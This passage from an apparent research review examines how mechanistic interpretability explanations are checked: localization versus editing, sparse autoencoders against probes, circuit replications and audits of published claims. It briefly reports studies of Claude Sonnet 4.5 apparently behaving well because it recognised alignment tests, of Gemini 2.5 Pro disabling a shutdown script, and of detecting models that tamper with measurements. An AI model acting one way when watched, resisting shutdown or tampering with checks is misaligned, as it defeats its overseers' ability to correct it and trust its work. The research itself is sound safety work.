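Practical use seems like a more direct check. If an explanation correctly identifies where a model stores a fact, a researcher should be able to change the fact there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. On a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", the method adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. It then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers that bring back most of the probability are where the model supposedly stores the fact.

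The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, then used a method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one by editing a single layer. The edits did not work best in the layers that tracing identified for each fact, although they should have if tracing indicates where to edit. In layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

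ROME worked so well almost everywhere that its results varied too little to leave much to explain. But across four editing methods and five versions of the task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added only about 3 points even when the researchers designed the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible.

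The result from Hase and colleagues undermines the use of editing to confirm a location. ROME averaged more than 96% of the largest possible change in every layer they tried except the last, so an edit would usually have succeeded even if a researcher had chosen the wrong layer. Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is wrong. It may correctly show where information about a fact passes through the model, while an edit somewhere else overrides that information.

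### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Researchers have also compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods on practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). They expected a detector built from a few SAE features to do well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would rely on meaningful concepts instead of accidental patterns in the training data.

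The prediction failed. A linear probe trained directly on the activations had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single SAE features couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Probes on the SAEs' reconstructions also did worse than probes on the original activations, so the SAEs had lost some relevant information.

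The SAEs did help find faults in the data. One feature responded to question marks, and it separated harmless requests from harmful ones because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes under harder conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The SAE probes sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. Simpler methods could also find accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well as SAEs could. A related post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers worked hard to find a strong alternative.

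These results count against SAEs as tools for such tasks, but their implications for the features are less clear. Smith and colleagues point out that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could perform worse than a probe. They ended up unsure whether their original prediction was sound, but still gave SAE research a lower priority.

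### The case for judging by practical tasks

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but came to think they had learned far more from trying to use SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real goal and trying the simplest methods first. The task can be a test of understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, but its result should not depend on interpretability concepts. For example, they would find a vector that makes a model blackmail someone more convincing than a feature labelled as causing blackmail.

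Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests. Researchers suspected that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. If so, suppressing that recognition should make it misbehave. They subtracted a vector associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

This was a risky prediction about an unexpected failure, and it came true. Its value as evidence depends on how the researchers chose the vector, since changing a model's activations can have side effects. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. If the researchers had kept trying vectors until misbehaviour appeared, the result would have been circular. Google DeepMind recommends choosing the vector by how well it suppresses recognition of the test, without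 considering the rate of misbehaviour.

Shlegeris had already come to prefer practical tasks to faithfulness scores after his work on causal scrubbing. One task he suggests, in his comment on Redwood Research's post, is detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue that included him and Nanda, argues for relying on such tasks on the grounds that a field is healthier when people can evaluate its work in simple ways.

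*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this standard would select for work that beats methods that ignore a model's internals, whether or not the work produces any understanding. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Others replied that most progress comes from modest, practical steps. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that deep causal theories eventually lead to new techniques, as genetics did for epidemiology.

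The critics are right that a true explanation can be useless for a given task. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Google DeepMind's researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the task first. They added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. An accurate account of the attention heads involved would not have improved this fix. Failing to beat a simple method is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is false.

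### What a useful tool has to beat

A tool's success supports its explanation only if the tool would have done worse with a false one. Suppose the researcher uses her account of layer L to correct 100 of the model's mistakes about capitals:

| Method (invented results) | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|
| Edit L, as the explanation suggests | 90 |
| Make the same kind of edit in other layers | 88 |
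| Train the model on a list of correct capitals | 95 |

The second row is a placebo because it keeps everything about the tool except the claim being tested. It shows that the explanation contributed almost nothing, which is also what Hase and colleagues found for tracing. If edits in other layers had corrected only 30 mistakes, the 90 corrections would have been good evidence that L matters, even though training on a list still worked better.

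The comparison in the third row shows whether anyone needs the tool. It is fair only if the simple method gets the same data and as much effort as the interpretability method. Otherwise, the tool may win just because the alternative was carelessly chosen. If a tool beats a strong alternative but not its own placebo, it is useful for some reason other than its explanation.

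## Repeated analyses and audits of published explanations

Researchers can also check a published explanation by analysing the same kind of network again, with a different method or a different team. The check is useful only if the second analysis could have contradicted the first.

### Two explanations of the same small networks

Three teams have explained small networks that learn group operations. A group is a set of elements with a rule that combines any two of them into an element of the set, subject to a few conditions. The main example is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. The network receives two elements and outputs their combination. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same task, notes that the test data contain new pairs of elements already seen in training, so the network can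 succeed on them only by learning the rule.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each element as a matrix, a square grid of numbers. Multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. On a 12-hour clock, adding 3 and 4 means turning by 90° and then by 120°, or 210° in total. To score a possible answer, the network turns back by that answer's angle and computes 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle that remains. The score is 2 for 7, where θ is 0°, and 1.73 for 8, where θ is 30°.

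For the rearrangements, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores, and keeping only that part of the scores reduced the test loss by 70%. The researchers also found the matrices in the network's input and output weights, and the products in its hidden activations. Ablating the parts that the explanation uses destroyed the network's performance, while ablating the rest did not reduce performance and often improved it.

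*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) explained the same kind of network differently. According to the paper, the network works out the answer using sets called cosets. One kind of coset, in this example, is the set of all 24 rearrangements that move an object from one given place to another. If the first rearrangement moves an object from place 1 to place 3, and the second moves it from place 3 to place 5, their combination moves it from place 1 to place 5. Stander and colleagues tested this explanation with ablations and interchange interventions.

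Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both teams had missed. In the main example, the group's elements are rearrangements, and the network learns five evenly spaced vectors that each element's matrix permutes. The input a hidden unit receives from an element depends only on where that element sends one of the five vectors, so it can take five values, one for each of five cosets.

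The hidden units thus fit both accounts. An ablation that keeps everything the matrix account depends on also keeps the cosets, so its result cannot be evidence for one account over the other. It can only rule out explanations that depend on some other part of the network.

The third team compared the explanations by turning them into compact proofs. Proofs from their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, though the same team wrote all the proofs, and a weak guarantee can result from a weak proof rather than a weak explanation. The new explanation may also be incomplete, since more than half of the networks fell short of the 95% guarantee.

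### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis on purpose. The behaviour was again GPT-2 small's choice of the indirect object, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. It varied seven choices:

- the quantity that guides the search for a circuit
- what replaces an ablated activation
- which altered prompts supply the replacements
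- the measure used to evaluate the circuit
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. One of the four measures accounted for more than half of these, because most circuits evaluated with the other three did not meet the threshold.

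The median pair of circuits had an overlap of 4%, meaning that the two circuits shared 4% of the connections that appeared in either one. Much of this low overlap is due to differences in size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside a circuit of 10,000 has an overlap with it of only 0.1%. Based on the sizes that Mahale reports, about 47% of the pairs were so unequal in size that their overlap could not have exceeded 4%.

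Mahale also wrote a program that turns each circuit into a short description of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, such as "early layers, many components". Two analyses gave different descriptions 73% of the time. The most common description placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common in late layers. Among circuits of equal size, descriptions differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. So the circuits contain information about where the behaviour happens, but two competent analysts could still contradict each other.

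The circuits were not functionally interchangeable either. Two of them were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples. Mahale then calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that the circuits' accuracies would produce by chance. It was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

### Circuits that differ but work alike

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached the opposite conclusion about Pythia models. They had the models continue repeated sequences of words drawn from four frequency bands or a mixture. They ran ACDC on three samples of each of these five types in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

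In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 39% on average. Yet circuits worked about as well on another sample from their band as on their own. The researchers also took the connections that appeared only in one band's circuits and added them to a core shared by all. The resulting accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the connections came from.

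A transfer test like this could be too easy to pass, so the researchers built a case where it should fail. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, and used ablation to confirm that the rules relied on different components. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
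| Task | Indirect object | Copying, with a smaller study of subject–verb agreement |
| What varied | The analysis | The input words and the sample |
| Circuit accuracy | 51% to 95%, depending on size | About 86% to 96% on copying, except in the smallest model |
| Test of function | Do two circuits err on the same examples? | Does a circuit work on other inputs? |

The conflict comes partly from how the studies tested function. Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that, in all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of individual examples, well above Mahale's 60%. But circuits with accuracies of 86% to 96% would agree on roughly 76% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, so the higher agreement may reflect little more than higher accuracy. Two circuits can each work well on new inputs and still make different mistakes, so both studies could be right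 about the same pair.

Two circuits that make different mistakes may still contain the same mechanism. GPT-2 small rarely makes mistakes on this task, so most of a circuit's errors must come from ablating the rest of the model, which could disturb each circuit differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions between bands, which succeeded at least 94% of the time in every model except the smallest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swaps worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the activation may already contain the answer regardless of how the model found it.

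The result of a repeated analysis probably also depends on what is varied. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same search method, ACDC, throughout their main comparison. When they switched to a method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients, circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four largest Pythia models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

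The copying task alone doesn't explain their result, since connections also transferred well in the study of subject–verb agreement. The model might still matter. Mahale has registered a repeat of the indirect-object study that keeps the task but changes the model to Pythia-160m. It would also help to run the transfer test on Mahale's more accurate circuits, comparing only circuits of the same size.

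### An agreement produced by a tie-breaking rule

Both studies compared circuits by their shared connections, but the result can depend on details that papers rarely report. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained networks to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. For each proof task, they listed the ten attention heads that the circuit used most in each network. The two networks' lists overlapped by 0.67 on average, which suggests that the networks share much of their mechanism.

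However, many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by choosing whichever head came first in its numbering. It used the same numbering for both networks, so it tended to pick the same heads in each. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores, the overlap fell to 0.03.

A high overlap between circuits needs to be compared with a random baseline. Two extractions of a circuit from the same network overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80 when compared by groups of connections. At 75% sparsity, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

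Some results stayed the same when the analysis changed. For example, Sheng and Fu found the same ranking of three training conditions by circuit size when they repeated the extraction or represented attention heads differently. But two analyses can produce circuits of the same size that contain different components.

### How far SAE features recur

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, repeatedly trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the random initialization. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. Rarely active features averaged 0.51, while the most frequently active ones averaged 0.96. A language model also tended to give similar labels to the features in high-similarity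 pairs.

The 0.80 is close to a best case, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. They cite earlier work in which the overlap between runs was as low as 30%. The 30% and the 75% recurrence that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small come from different measures, so the three numbers can't be ranked.

SAEs can recover the true features closely and still have low consistency across runs. In one artificial dataset with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 features matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77, because different runs used their spare features differently. Song and colleagues warn that even highly consistent features may support false explanations.

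Changing the size of an SAE's dictionary also changes which features it contains. Lin and Liu describe a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. Features of the larger dictionary could also break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. A feature that a researcher reports finding in a model may therefore reflect the dictionary size she chose.

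### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between two analyses is strong evidence only if they would rarely agree on a false explanation. In the first section's example, 20% of explanations are true, and true ones pass 95% of the time. If false ones pass 20% of the time, passing one test raises the chance that an explanation is true from 20% to 54%. Passing a second test with the same pass rates and independent errors raises it to 85%. If the same explanations pass both tests, the chance stays at 54%, even if the tests look very different.

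Sheng and Fu's numbering of heads is an extreme example, because the shared rule alone produced most of the agreement. Shared assumptions are usually harder to spot. Mahale ran searches with the same software library as Bayat Makou and colleagues, so an error in its code could affect both studies. Mahale found that one of the library's seven search objectives didn't run on the task. That fault was visible, but one that only slightly changed the scores could lead two teams to agree on the same mistake.

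Using separate teams doesn't make two analyses independent if both teams patch activations from the same altered prompts. One team can produce fairly independent evidence by using tests that would fail for different reasons. Researchers can check for independence by running both analyses where there is nothing to find, such as on random scores, and seeing how often they agree. They also need a case where the analyses should disagree, such as the networks with two rules.

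### Audits of what papers claim

Repeating analyses takes a lot of work, so some researchers have audited the papers instead. Lin and Liu looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment's result supports a causal claim. For example, if patching head H changes the output from "Paris" to "Rome", this supports the claim that H normally carries information about the country only if the patch didn't work through a normally inactive pathway.

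They first examined ten papers, reading beyond the abstracts. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so in part.

Two people then coded 30 papers. Again, they recorded no dedicated section, and they found that 19 papers substituted a score for assumptions under a strict rule and 26 did under a looser one. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper had such a section. The search of ten papers, which one coder carried out, is therefore stronger evidence that papers lack one.

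Lin and Liu also chose the papers deliberately instead of sampling at random, so the counts don't estimate how common the practice is in the field. The two coders often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.43 on whether a paper substituted a score and 0.26 on whether it disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule could also explain it.

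In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compared the strength of papers' claims with the strength of their methods. They used three levels: observing a correlation, changing something and measuring the average effect, and establishing what a part does or that a mechanism is unique. If researchers ablate some heads and say they have found "the circuit", their method is at the second level but their claim is at the third.

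Their pilot study covered 186 claims from 50 papers. The wording was stronger than the method justified in 53.5% of the claims they could score, or 47% if they excused common phrases such as "the circuit". They treated "may encode" the same as "encodes", so the figures measure how often a hurried reader could misread the papers rather than how many findings are false. The scale also puts causal scrubbing at the top level, although false explanations can pass it.

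The language model Claude Opus 4.5 produced the first set of labels, and seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, repeated the work with the same instructions. Their agreement on the strength of claims was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Joshi and colleagues treat this only as a check of consistency, because the models may have learned the same habits from similar training data.

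### Proposals for disclosure and standing review

Lin and Liu want papers to include a section that says whether a claim is causal and lists the assumptions it needs. Authors would also test at least one assumption, or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that these sections could become boilerplate. Sheng and Fu ask for more specific details, including the tie-breaking rule and the random baseline.

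Mahale proposes a numerical standard for official filings. A company would run every defensible analysis and file a description only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of them produced it, depending on how strict the regulator is. In the GPT-2 study, 41% of the analyses produced the most common description. This standard measures stability, so a false description could meet it if all the analyses shared the assumption that made the description false.

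In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a permanent system alongside peer review. Researchers would post replications, failed replications and criticisms on a shared platform and revise them at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and a separate record would show which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. This record could reveal that two apparently separate confirmations depend on the same experiment or assumption.

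Lan and colleagues use the group-operations dispute as their opening example of why the field needs audits. General guidelines might not have resolved it. One of their sample guidelines is to test causal claims with ablations or patching, and both original teams had already run ablations. The third team made progress by finding the structure that the two explanations shared, and then using a test on which the explanations did not all score equally well.
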